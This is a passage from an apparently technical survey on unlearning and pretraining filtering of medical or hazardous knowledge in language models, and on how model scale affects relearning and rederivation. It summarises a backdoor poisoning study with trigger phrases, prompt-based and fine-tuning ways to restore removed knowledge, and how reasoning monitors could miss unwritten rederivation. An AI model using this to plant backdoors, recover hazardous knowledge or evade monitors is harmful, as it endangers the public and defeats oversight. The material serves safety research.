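The claim about popularity has better support than the claim about size, but it also depends on the method's settings. Borisiuk and colleagues varied $\lambda$, the weight that gradient difference puts on the retain set, in the 8-billion-parameter model. At $\lambda = 0.3$, the model scored 0.68 on the popular facts and 0.94 on the retain set. The closest match for rare facts was at $\lambda = 0.1$, where it scored 0.71 on the rare facts and 0.90 on the retain set. Removing popular facts therefore did slightly less damage at about the same degree of forgetting. The main difference was that the score on popular facts responded more sharply to $\lambda$. Between $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.6$, it ranged from 0.23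 to 0.98, while the score on rare facts ranged only from 0.71 to 0.82.

Fine-tuning may explain part of this. Before fine-tuning, the largest Llama model scored 0.05 on the rarest 15% of the facts and 0.54 on the most popular 15%. Afterward, it scored 0.97 and 1.00. The model had therefore learned nearly all of the rare facts shortly before unlearning, whereas it knew about half of the popular ones before fine-tuning.

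The same group separated the two sources of knowledge in *Anatomy of Unlearning* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026). They took facts about cities that Llama-3.1-8B could already recall and unlearned the rarest or most popular 5%, either from the released model or from a copy first fine-tuned on the facts. Each cell gives the score on the targeted facts before and after gradient ascent.

| Model | Rare facts | Popular facts |
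|---|---|---|
| Released model | 0.69 → 0.48 | 0.77 → 0.92 |
| Fine-tuned copy | 0.99 → 0.35 | 0.94 → 0.21 |

In the released model, gradient ascent, NPO and gradient difference all raised the score on the popular facts they were meant to remove. Borisiuk and colleagues suggest that the procedure acts as further training on familiar material. That would be surprising for gradient ascent, which lowers the probability of the correct answer, and a change in how the model phrases its answers might also explain the rise. Fine-tuning reversed the order of difficulty. In the fine-tuned copy, gradient ascent removed popular facts more thoroughly than rare ones, and the retain score fell from 0.99 to 0.73.

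*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) tested two models that read both text and images, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. It found that fine-tuned knowledge collapsed within the first epoch of unlearning, while pretrained knowledge decayed much more slowly. UNLamb, like TOFU, may therefore make removal look easier than it is for knowledge learned in pretraining.

More exposure sometimes makes a fact easier to remove. The facts that Wu and colleagues taught in several wordings were usually easier to unlearn, even though the models had recalled them better beforehand. Krishnan and colleagues also varied the wording of their frequent biographies, but found these harder to unlearn. One difference is that Wu and colleagues used statements of the facts for both unlearning and testing, whereas Krishnan and colleagues unlearned from questions and tested on both questions and biographies. Repetition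 in many wordings may make a fact easier to remove when the forget set resembles the training text, and harder when it doesn't.

If a fact's frequency matters, it probably matters more as models grow, because developers often train larger models on more text. If a model has ten times the parameters and ten times the training text, a typical fact appears in that text about ten times as often, which is the same ratio as between Krishnan and colleagues' two groups. They trained every model size on the same text, so their trend excludes this effect and may understate how much harder removal becomes. Nobody has checked this directly at large scale. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that unlearning experiments have mostly used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

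## Filtering medical text from pretraining at increasing scale

Developers who expect common knowledge to be hard to remove from a large model can instead try to keep it out by deleting the relevant text before training. Experiments on this filtering test whether knowledge is easier to exclude from larger models, which is a different question from whether it is easier to remove from them after training.

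The two questions are connected, though. Apart from the filter's mistakes, a filtered model has trained only on the retain set, and perfect unlearning would reproduce such a model. How much medicine a large filtered model still learns is therefore a rough guide to what a large model would know after perfect removal.

Rathi and Radford report that filtering benefited more from scale than unlearning did in any of the experiments. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. Width grew from 448 to 2,048 dimensions and depth from 7 to 32 layers, and the larger models trained on more text. They chose medicine as the domain to forget, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and biology was the closest domain they wanted to keep. They counted virology, human physiology and drug treatments as medicine, but not public health, psychology or genetics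 without a medical use.

### Filtering documents and filtering tokens

Document filtering drops every page that a classifier marks as medical. This discards non-medical text, since only about half of the tokens on those pages were medical by Rathi and Radford's labels. It also misses medical passages on unmarked pages, because only 23% of the pages contained no medical tokens.

Token filtering removes individual words and phrases from training in one of two ways. Loss masking leaves a medical token in the text but skips the training update for predicting it, so the model still uses the token as context for what follows. Token removal replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model neither receives it as input nor learns to predict it.

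Rathi and Radford identified medical tokens using a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They used Claude models to pick out 600 of its latents with medical meanings. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it activated one and stood next to a token already marked as medical. To label billions of tokens with little compute, they then trained a simple probe to imitate these labels, using the internal activity of a small language model that reads text in both directions. The probe agreed with the labels on about 89% of tokens.

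### Results at the largest size

At 1.8 billion parameters, token removal produced a compute slowdown of about 7,000× on medical text, compared with about 30× for document filtering. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and made no difference in other subjects.

Token filtering also cut the share of factually correct answers to open-ended health questions by a factor of up to 20, as judged by another language model. One model trained with loss masking attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media.

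Probes trained on the internal activity of filtered models distinguished medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as probes on unfiltered models, and the small gap closed as the models grew. A network can therefore represent a subject as distinct while containing very little knowledge of it, which is another reason for caution with Wybitul and colleagues' entanglement measures.

### What a compute slowdown measures

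Suppose that an unfiltered model trained with compute $C$ has a loss of $AC^{-a}$ on medical text, and a filtered model has a loss of $BC^{-b}$. To find the compute $C'$ at which an unfiltered model would match the filtered one, set the two losses equal:

$$A\,(C')^{-a} = B\,C^{-b} \quad\Rightarrow\quad C' = \left(\frac{A}{B}\right)^{1/a} C^{\,b/a}$$

The slowdown is then

$$\frac{C}{C'} = \left(\frac{B}{A}\right)^{1/a} C^{\,1-b/a}$$

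It grows with compute whenever $b$ is smaller than $a$, and Rathi and Radford found that the filtered models' medical loss fell more slowly. But $C'$ also grows as long as $b$ is above zero, so the filtered model keeps getting better at medicine even as it falls further behind the unfiltered one.

The next table shows this calculation for invented values, $a = 0.10$ and $b = 0.05$, starting from a slowdown of 10.

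| Compute | Unfiltered loss | Filtered loss | Slowdown | Compute an unfiltered model would need to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.78 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1.89 | 3.00 | 100 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.19 | 2.38 | 1,000 | 10 |

The slowdown and the filtered model's medical ability both rise a hundredfold from the top row to the bottom, with ability measured by the compute an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered model. If a model became useful to a poisoner at a loss of 2.38, an unfiltered model would reach that point at a compute of 10 and a filtered one at 10,000, so filtering would greatly delay the danger but not prevent it.

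The same reasoning converts the measured slowdowns into equivalent model sizes. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If tokens grow in step with parameters, compute grows as the square of the parameter count, so a 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to an unfiltered model about 84 times smaller. The largest model trained with token removal was therefore about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters. With document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model has about 330 million parameters.

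Neither would be a competent doctor, so absolute ability is low at these sizes regardless of the filter. Misuse risk depends on the absolute ability of a filtered model hundreds of times larger, and a growing slowdown doesn't determine that ability.

The slowdown would probably grow with model size even if larger networks stored knowledge no more separately than small ones. Roland and colleagues' explanation for their never-taught models also applies here. A larger unfiltered model learns more that is specific to medicine, so filtering causes a larger loss.

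### A second experiment, with fine-tuning

Rathi and Radford also tested how quickly fine-tuning could teach the filtered models medicine. They fine-tuned each model on medical research articles from PubMed until its loss on such articles matched the unfiltered model's, and compared the results with those for RMU, an unlearning method. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up as a model treated with RMU. Loss masking required 3 times as many, and document filtering 1.5 times as many.

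RMU started at about three times the loss of token removal, but most of the difference disappeared within a few steps. Larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of pretraining compute under every method, and this share shrank fastest for RMU.

Shares can mislead because pretraining compute grows quickly. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) gives absolute numbers from an independent experiment on the same kind of text, with four models from 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. The filter removed the 20% of the corpus that was most medical. Glarou and Jaggi also tested token removal, RMU applied on top of document filtering, and their own method, which adds unlearning to pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps, their method takes one gradient-ascent step on the most strongly medical documents the filter removed. The table shows how many million PubMed tokens each model needed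 to match the unfiltered model's loss.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token removal | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with gradient ascent during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

With document filtering, the number of documents needed to teach a model the filtered knowledge fell only slightly as models got larger, although it fell about twelvefold as a share of pretraining text. The absolute number matters more to someone who has to collect dangerous documents.

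Token removal worked better as model size grew, but part of the jump at the largest size may come from a change in the filter, which removed 15% of tokens for the smaller models and 20% for the largest. Token removal's advantage over document filtering was about 2 times at 1.03 billion parameters, much smaller than the nearly 9 times at 1.8 billion in Rathi and Radford's experiment.

All of these token counts are small. The largest model with token removal caught up after 230,000 tokens, about as much text as one long novel, which is probably too little to teach much medicine. The unfiltered model had trained on general web pages, so a filtered model can match it on PubMed partly by learning how research articles are written. Matching the loss is therefore fairly easy, and the test probably understates how much medical knowledge was still missing.

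Gradient ascent during pretraining shows the clearest improvement with model size. Undoing it took 3 times as many fine-tuning tokens as undoing document filtering in the smallest model, and 20 times as many in the largest. Glarou and Jaggi reduced its strength for the largest model, which if anything should have weakened the trend. But they trained each model only once, and even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining text.

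Their results can also be used to check how filtering affects adjacent knowledge. Dividing the increase in loss on biology exam questions by the increase on medical ones, both measured before any fine-tuning, gives the biology lost per unit of medicine lost.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token removal | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with gradient ascent during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
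| 113 million | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 224 million | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 521 million | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 1,030 million | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

Neither filter became more selective as models grew. For the same reduction in medical ability, token removal harmed biology at least as much as document filtering did, although Rathi and Radford found that it reaches the same medical loss with less harm to biology. The two findings are compatible because document filtering would have to remove more documents to match token removal's effect on medicine, and removing more may do proportionally more harm to biology.

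Gradient ascent during pretraining became more selective as models grew, with most of the change below 521 million parameters. This is some of the better evidence that larger models lose less adjacent knowledge, though these models never properly learned medicine. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that larger models develop distinct representations of medicine earlier in training, so gradient ascent disrupts fewer features shared with other subjects. They did not look inside the models to check. The biology questions are only a small part of a general exam, so the individual ratios are probably noisy.

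### Labelling errors in larger models

Because no classifier catches everything, Rathi and Radford tested how labeling errors affect filtering. They flipped some of their probe's labels at random and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the data filtered with those labels. The added errors made filtering much less effective. The first few did the most harm, and further errors mattered less and less.

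Shilov and colleagues saw the same sensitivity in their bilingual stories, where a filtered model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly once the filter missed even a little Spanish. Under selective gradient masking, by contrast, leakage fell as models grew. Realistic filters can also be imprecise. One classifier they describe caught 98% of the text on hazardous biology, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless, and using it meant discarding over 8% of the training data.

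The missed 2% may be more dangerous in larger models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They planted documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to teach the models to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked at every model size with 250, although these made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest's.

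If hazardous knowledge worked the same way, filters would have to improve as models grow. Suppose that 0.1% of the text is hazardous and a filter catches 98% of it. If a model with 600 million parameters had 12 billion tokens of training text, it would be trained on 240,000 hazardous tokens. A model with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens would be trained on 5.2 million. To bring that back down to 240,000, the filter would have to catch about 99.9% of the hazardous text.

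Rathi and Radford propose a remedy that requires only a weak classifier. A developer can set the classifier's threshold so low that it discards nearly all the medical text along with much of everything else. A large enough model then learns the other subjects from what remains, because it needs fewer examples than a smaller model. In their experiments with loss masking, models trained with stricter thresholds came closer to the ideal of high medical loss and low loss elsewhere as they grew to 521 million parameters. At any given size, however, stricter thresholds worsened performance across the board.

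These findings conflict less than they seem to, mainly because the studies measure different things. Souly and colleagues count the absolute number of documents needed to teach a behaviour, while Rathi and Radford measure how far a filtered model lags behind an unfiltered one. A filter with a fixed error rate lets through more medical text as the corpus grows, so the filtered model learns more medicine. Its slowdown relative to the unfiltered model can still increase, as the worked example showed.

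The targets also differ. A backdoor is a single association repeated in all 250 documents, whereas medicine consists of many facts, and a model learns nothing about thrombosis from a missed page about botulism. This difference in breadth is consistent with a finding in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data. Their poisoning result is probably a better guide to filtering a narrow hazard, such as one crucial step in making a toxin, than to filtering a whole subject.

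However, a model that can learn chemistry from little text can also learn medicine that way, so the strict threshold helps only if it cuts medical text by a much larger factor than it cuts the rest. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the trend could reverse if very large models learn dangerous abilities from the few samples the filter misses. In the derivation above, the filtered loss would then start to fall faster than the unfiltered loss, and the slowdown would shrink. They recommend testing this beyond 7 billion parameters.

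Evidence from larger models is limited. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering. They cite one finding that filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, but add that such cases are hard to compare because developers often don't report how much data they filtered.

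Strict thresholds may also harm frontier models more than the models in these experiments. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri and Duchi, 2026) studied filters meant to improve the quality of training text when compute is plentiful and text is scarce. It found that with enough compute, not filtering worked best. Rathi and Radford's largest model needed only a small part of the text on the web, so discarding some of it did little harm. A developer who already trains on nearly all the available text can't replace what a strict filter removes.

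## Relearning and rederivation in larger models

A developer who can't afford to filter the training text has to remove knowledge after training, and anyone who then gets the weights can try to restore it. Larger models therefore make removal easier only if the removal lasts. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, larger models had better general abilities than smaller ones after forgetting a similar amount, but that advantage matters little if brief fine-tuning restores the forgotten text.

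Removed knowledge can come back through relearning, which is further training, or through rederivation, in which the model works it out from what it still knows or is told. Larger models are probably better at both, so even if knowledge can be removed from them more cleanly, that advantage has to outweigh both effects for removal to be easier overall.

### Measuring relearning

Researchers can measure how easily an unlearned model relearns by the amount of data, or the number of training steps, it needs to regain its original performance on the forget set. They often instead give every model the same amount of training and measure how much performance returns, but the result then depends on when they stop. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), a model that relearned two of five forgotten topics correctly answered 3 of 60 questions about the other three topics after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and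 9 after 1,000. The learning rate also affects the result, and the best rate may differ between small and large models.

The cost of relearning means little without a baseline from a never-taught model of the same size. Let $C_u$ be the relearning cost of the unlearned model and $C_0$ the cost of teaching the same material to the never-taught one. The ratio

$$\frac{C_u}{C_0}$$

is close to 1 if the unlearned model has no head start, and close to 0 if unlearning only suppressed the knowledge. For misuse, what matters is $C_u$ itself, which can fall as models grow even if the ratio stays at 1.

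*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) plots recovery in unlearned models alongside recovery in a model trained without the forget set. Answers stay hard to extract from the model trained without the forget set throughout, and one version of NPO stays close to it.

Another safeguard is to fine-tune on some of the forgotten facts and test the model on others. If the facts are independent, fine-tuning can't teach the model the answers to the test questions, so any improvement must come from knowledge that was still in the weights. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes such tests on the years of historical events, random birthdays, and exam questions split so that no subject appears in both sets. With every unlearning method, the retrained model kept well over half its original accuracy on the held-out facts.

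A comparison between model sizes should also start from equal forgetting and equal retained ability. If the larger model has forgotten less, it needs less training to return to its original level. If unlearning has damaged one model more than the other, the more damaged one may relearn slowly just because it is a worse model.

### Why a ruined model can look resistant

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, give a clear example of this last problem. They unlearned TOFU's invented authors from a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters by setting the largest 3% of its MLP weights to zero. They measured what remained by extraction strength, which is 1 minus the share of an answer the model must see before it can complete the rest. The pruned model scored 0.033 both before and after fine-tuning on the retain set. A model never trained on the invented authors scored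 0.060 before and 0.059 after, so the pruned model appeared to retain less about them than a model that had never learned about them, but the pruned model's utility had fallen to zero.

Random noise can produce a similar illusion. When Chen and colleagues added noise to the MLP weights of Qwen2.5-14B, its score on hazardous cybersecurity questions fell further during later fine-tuning than the score of a model they had put through unlearning. The noise had removed almost none of Qwen's knowledge, so fine-tuning had little to recover.

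Other recovery tests can mislead in the same way. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, found that when repeated unlearning had severely damaged a model, adversarial prompts, rounding the weights and worked examples in the prompt did not recover the knowledge. Fine-tuning often restored both the forgotten knowledge and the model's other abilities, but in some cases it couldn't repair the damage.

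*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) offers a way to detect this kind of damage. The method uses the squared gradient to measure how sensitive the model's loss is to each weight, and records how much this pattern changes during unlearning. The change is measured separately for the forget set, adjacent text from the same domain, and unrelated text. The method classes an update as globally destructive if the change on unrelated text is at least 75% of the larger of the other two changes and more than 1% in absolute terms. It classes an update as collateral dominant if the change on adjacent text is at least as large as the change on the forget set.

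On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU changed the pattern by 7.1% for hazardous text, 6.0% for adjacent text and 0.2% for unrelated text. Perplexity rose about a hundredfold on adjacent text but didn't change on unrelated text. A test of general ability would have missed this increase, as would a relearning study that used such a test to check its models for damage.

Ataee and Triantafillou tested models from 3 to 32 billion parameters, but the models came from different families, so the results can't establish a trend with size. They found that the same method can fall into different classes depending on the model. A test of one method on a small and a large network could therefore compare recovery in a lightly edited model with recovery in a broken one.

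### Relearning at 1 and 3 billion parameters

No published study seems to have unlearned the same knowledge from networks that differ only in size and then measured how fast each relearned it. The experiments on filtering and on removable modules covered a range of sizes, but the larger models were also trained on more text. Selective gradient masking was tested for relearning at only one size.

The closest evidence for ordinary unlearning methods comes from Chen and colleagues, who used the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models. The larger model is wider and has 28 layers instead of 16. After unlearning, they fine-tuned each model for one pass on the retain set, the forget set or both. The table gives extraction strength after unlearning and its average rise over the three kinds of fine-tuning. Selective pruning and forget–retain pruning (FRP), Chen and colleagues' own method, both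 delete parts of the network that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

| Method | After unlearning, 1 billion | After unlearning, 3 billion | Rise, 1 billion | Rise, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never taught | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.120 | 0.193 | 0.230 |
| Gradient difference | 0.123 | 0.195 | 0.198 | 0.267 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.106 |
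| RMU | 0.105 | 0.054 | 0.420 | 0.284 |
| Selective pruning | 0.124 | 0.187 | 0.079 | 0.204 |
| FRP | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.029 | 0.049 |

The larger model regained more under four of the six methods. But under every method, the model that had forgotten more thoroughly regained less. The results could therefore reflect how well each method happened to work on each model rather than the model's size. Chen and colleagues mostly used default settings for the existing methods and a single random seed.

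NPO is the best case for the larger model, which forgot more than the smaller one, kept all of its utility and regained slightly less after fine-tuning. RMU looks even better on average, but when the fine-tuning data included both the forget and retain sets, extraction strength rose to about 0.75 at both sizes.

FRP has a setting that trades forgetting against damage, and using a different value for each model allows a nearly fair comparison. The smaller model ended at an extraction strength of 0.099 with 83% of the never-taught model's utility, and the larger one at 0.093 with 84%. The average rise was 0.058 in both. Taken at face value, size made no difference once forgetting and damage were about equal. However, the rises also agree to three decimal places for each of the three kinds of fine-tuning, which is odd for separate runs and may be a mistake in the table.

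The same fine-tuning raised extraction strength by 0.016 in the larger never-taught model and by 0.008 in the smaller one. Both increases are tiny, but a bigger increase in the larger model is what one would expect if larger models learn faster.

*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) tested the same two Llama models with a method that stops suppressing a token once the model is sufficiently unsure of it. The paper's overall score combines utility with two measures of forgetting. Before relearning, the score was 0.80–0.81 for the smaller model and 0.84–0.85 for the larger one, mainly because the larger model had higher utility. One pass of fine-tuning on the forget set then cut the score by 69% on average, to roughly 0.25. SimNPO scored about 0.25 on the smaller model without any relearning, because the model had barely forgotten anything.

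Toufikuzzaman and colleagues average the 69% over both models, so it doesn't show whether the larger one kept its lead. Even if it did, a lead of 0.04 is small beside a loss of almost 0.6. They think that the method moves the model just far enough to hide the forgotten text, with no margin of safety. (The method also trains only adapters, so anyone who received the adapters separately from the weights could recover everything by leaving them out.)

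Xu and colleagues found that a model can recover from unlearning with little training. Gradient ascent with a penalty for changing predictions on retained text lowered Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate. A single pass through the forget set brought it back to about 77%. Relearning from retained or unrelated text also worked, but more slowly. These results can't show how scale affects relearning, because the two models tested, Yi-6B and Qwen2.5-7B, are nearly equal in size and were given different material.

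### Recovery by rewording the question

*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (Shah, Hu and Le, 2025) is the one study that correlates recovery with parameter count, and it tests recovery through prompting rather than further training. Shah, Hu and Le unlearned Harry Potter and facts about US senators from four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. They then asked each question plainly and again with an appeal to authority, such as the claim that the questioner is a records official. The two unlearning methods were WHP, which retrains the model to give generic answers, and gradient ascent with a penalty for changing predictions on retained text. The table shows how many percentage points the appeal to authority added to the share of correct answers.

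| Subject and method | OPT, 2.7 billion | Llama 2, 7 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Llama 2, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, WHP | +6.7 | +1.0 | +11.7 | −5.3 |
| Harry Potter, gradient ascent | +16.3 | +16.3 | +17.0 | +15.7 |
| Senators, WHP | −0.3 | +2.3 | +5.0 | +18.3 |
| Senators, gradient ascent | +5.0 | +13.3 | +14.0 | +16.7 |

Shah and colleagues divide each gain by the model's score on the plain question. For Harry Potter with gradient ascent, this gives a correlation of −0.96 between model size and recovery. The correlation mostly reflects how many plain questions each model still answered correctly after unlearning, which is the same problem of unequal starting points. The smallest model answered 4.3% correctly and the largest 16.0%, so although the gains are almost identical, dividing by these scores makes the smallest model's gain look nearly four times as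 big. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that removed knowledge is harder to recover from larger models.

For the senators, the larger models gained more percentage points with both methods. With WHP, this may be partly because the method had hardly worked on the largest model, whose recall across all phrasings fell only from 55.5% to 50.6%. Only two of the four models, both Llama 2, belong to the same family. The larger of the two gained less than the smaller on Harry Potter and more on the senators.

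### Why relearning is fast, and where separation could help

Two explanations of fast relearning bear on whether the room in a larger network would make removal last.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked at the directions along which a model's internal activity varies. A few directions account for most of the variation in Llama-3.1-8B, and these are shared by many different texts. Unlearning mainly changes the activity along these directions, and relearning easily changes it back. In a simplified model of training, the share of the change along direction $k$ that relearning reverses is about

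$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction, $T$ is the number of relearning steps and $c$ is a constant. If $c\,\sigma_k^2$ is 0.1, then 30 steps reverse 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, 30 steps reverse 3%.

Xiao and colleagues used this to design a method that works on the low-variance directions. On hazardous cybersecurity questions, RMU lowered the model's accuracy from 57.6% to 28.7%, and relearning on other questions restored it to 54.6%. Their best combination lowered accuracy to 25.9%, and relearning raised it only to 31.6%, with almost no loss on MMLU. They tested only models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, so the trend with size is unknown. If a larger network separates biology from chemistry mainly along low-variance directions, standard methods may make little use of that separation, and their changes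 would be easy to reverse.

According to Chen and colleagues, resistance to relearning depends on which weights the unlearning changes. During training, the update to each weight is proportional to the activity of its input. Fine-tuning on other subjects therefore hardly changes a weight whose input is active only on the forgotten subject, and an edit to that weight survives. Better separation should produce more such weights, so this is a plausible way for size to make removal last. The protection weakens when the fine-tuning data include the forgotten subject, because that text activates the inputs again. Separation may therefore protect much better against accidental recovery than against deliberate retraining on documents about the forgotten subject.

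### Working out what is missing

A model can rederive removed knowledge from facts that the removal left in place, hints scattered through the training text, or material in the prompt. There is little evidence on how model size affects each of these.

The 2024 essay on removing information from weights argued that models couldn't reinvent something like recursive programming from scratch, particularly without room to write out their reasoning. Models have become much better at long reasoning since then, so this may no longer be true. No published experiment seems to have removed a subject from models of several sizes and measured how much of it each could reconstruct.

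There is somewhat more evidence on whether models can infer a fact from scattered hints. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned models on examples that never state a fact but together imply it, such as the distances from an unnamed city to many known ones. The fine-tuned models could state the fact without writing out any reasoning and could use it in new tasks. This worked even in cases where the models couldn't work out the fact from the same examples in the prompt.

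In *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. This is the only comparison between model generations in this literature that bears on scale, but the two models differ in training as well as size, and the paper leaves a careful study of scale to later work. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies a related ability, using facts from earlier training to explain examples seen later. Together, these abilities would make relearning easier, because a few documents about a removed subject could be enough to recover it if the model can connect them to what it kept.

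Removing knowledge from a model doesn't stop it from using that knowledge when a user supplies it in the prompt. *UnUnlearning* (2024) uses its title as the name for this case, in which the model behaves as though it had never forgotten the material. It concludes that even exact unlearning, which is equivalent to never having trained on the data, can't control what a model does, and that developers will also need to filter inputs and outputs.

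The paper's argument doesn't depend on model size, but larger models are probably better at using supplied material. The skill that made prompt-based forgetting work better in Pawelczyk and colleagues' larger models would also help a model use a supplied textbook chapter whose contents unlearning was supposed to have erased.

### Setting the gains against the losses

A simple model, with invented exponents, shows how these effects combine. Let $N$ be a model's size as a multiple of some reference model. Suppose that better separation makes the removed knowledge harder to relearn by a factor of $N^p$, while faster learning makes it easier by a factor of $N^q$. If the reference model costs $R_0$ to restore, the cost at size $N$ is

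$$R(N) = R_0\,N^{p-q}$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.3$, making a model 16 times larger multiplies the effort needed to restore the removed knowledge by 1.74 because of separation and divides it by 2.30 because of faster learning. The larger model therefore needs $16^{-0.1} \approx 0.76$ times as much effort, or about 24% less, although its removal was cleaner. With the exponents swapped, it would need 32% more.

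Nobody has measured either exponent for ordinary unlearning, but Glarou and Jaggi's medical filtering results give a rough idea of the range. Between 113 million and 1.03 billion parameters, the number of tokens needed to catch up fell roughly as $N^{-0.12}$ after document filtering and rose as $N^{0.76}$ when gradient ascent accompanied pretraining. A filtered model has little left to separate, so the first exponent is a rough estimate of $-q$. The second suggests that a good method could more than offset that decline.

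Restoring removed knowledge can't reasonably be expected to take more training than teaching it to a model that never had it, unless the unlearning also makes the model worse at learning. This limit falls as models grow, because larger models learn faster. Approaching it also takes compute. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) damages the weights of an unlearned model, then retrains it to imitate the undamaged version on the material it should keep. More damage makes the model more resistant to relearning, but the repair then takes more compute.

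Rederivation adds a second cost, which presumably falls as models become more capable. Suppose it is $D(N) = D_0\,N^{-s}$. Whoever wants the knowledge will take the cheaper route, so the protection is worth

$$\min\big(R(N),\,D(N)\big)$$

The next table uses exponents that favour the larger model in relearning, with $p - q = 0.1$, $R_0 = 100$, $D_0 = 300$ and $s = 0.5$. Both costs are in the same arbitrary unit of money.

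| Size relative to the reference model | Cost of relearning | Cost of rederivation | Cheaper route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| 4 | 115 | 150 | 115 |
| 16 | 132 | 75 | 75 |
| 64 | 152 | 38 | 38 |

Protection grows with model size at first, then falls once rederiving the removed knowledge takes less effort than relearning it, which happens at about six times the reference size. Beyond that point, cleaner removal adds no protection. At 16 times the reference size, doubling the effort needed to relearn the knowledge would still leave the effort needed to recover it at 75.

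Cleaner removal could even reduce protection, since lower collateral damage leaves the model more to reason from and so reduces $D_0$.

### Private facts and hazardous subjects

How much of this applies depends on the purpose of the removal. A model effectively cannot rederive an arbitrary private fact, such as a stranger's birthday, from its other knowledge. Fast relearning also matters much less, because anyone who fine-tunes a model on the birthday already knows it. The main danger is that fine-tuning on other people's records, or on harmless text, restores the deleted birthday. If the weights no longer contain it, a model of any size can only guess it.

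For private facts, the useful test is to fine-tune on data that leave out the deleted facts, as Chen and colleagues did when they used the retain set alone. Extraction strength rose more in the larger model than in the smaller one with gradient ascent, gradient difference and selective pruning, and very slightly more with FRP. It rose less in the larger model with NPO (0.026 against 0.089) and RMU (0.068 against 0.307). A larger model may therefore be better for deleting private records, if the method suits it. This evidence comes from two models and one seed, and many personal facts are easier to infer than a birthday. For example, an employer's name often gives away the city.

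Hazardous subjects are a harder case because people who want to restore a model's knowledge of virology, for example, don't need the exact documents the developer removed. Any good text on the subject will do, and they can also put it in the prompt. Rederivation can fill only some of the gaps, because no model can deduce experimental results that nobody could have predicted.

The ways to recover removed knowledge also depend on access. Someone with the weights can fine-tune the model to relearn the knowledge or prompt it to rederive it, and can do both unobserved. A customer who reaches the model only through a company's servers and cannot fine-tune it is limited to prompting and reasoning. The essay argues that removing information the model could rediscover is still worthwhile for models served this way, because a model that has to work something out usually does so in its written reasoning,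 where a monitor can catch it. That benefit doesn't depend directly on size, but it shrinks if larger models need to write down less of their reasoning. The models in *Connecting the Dots* stated hidden facts without writing any reasoning.
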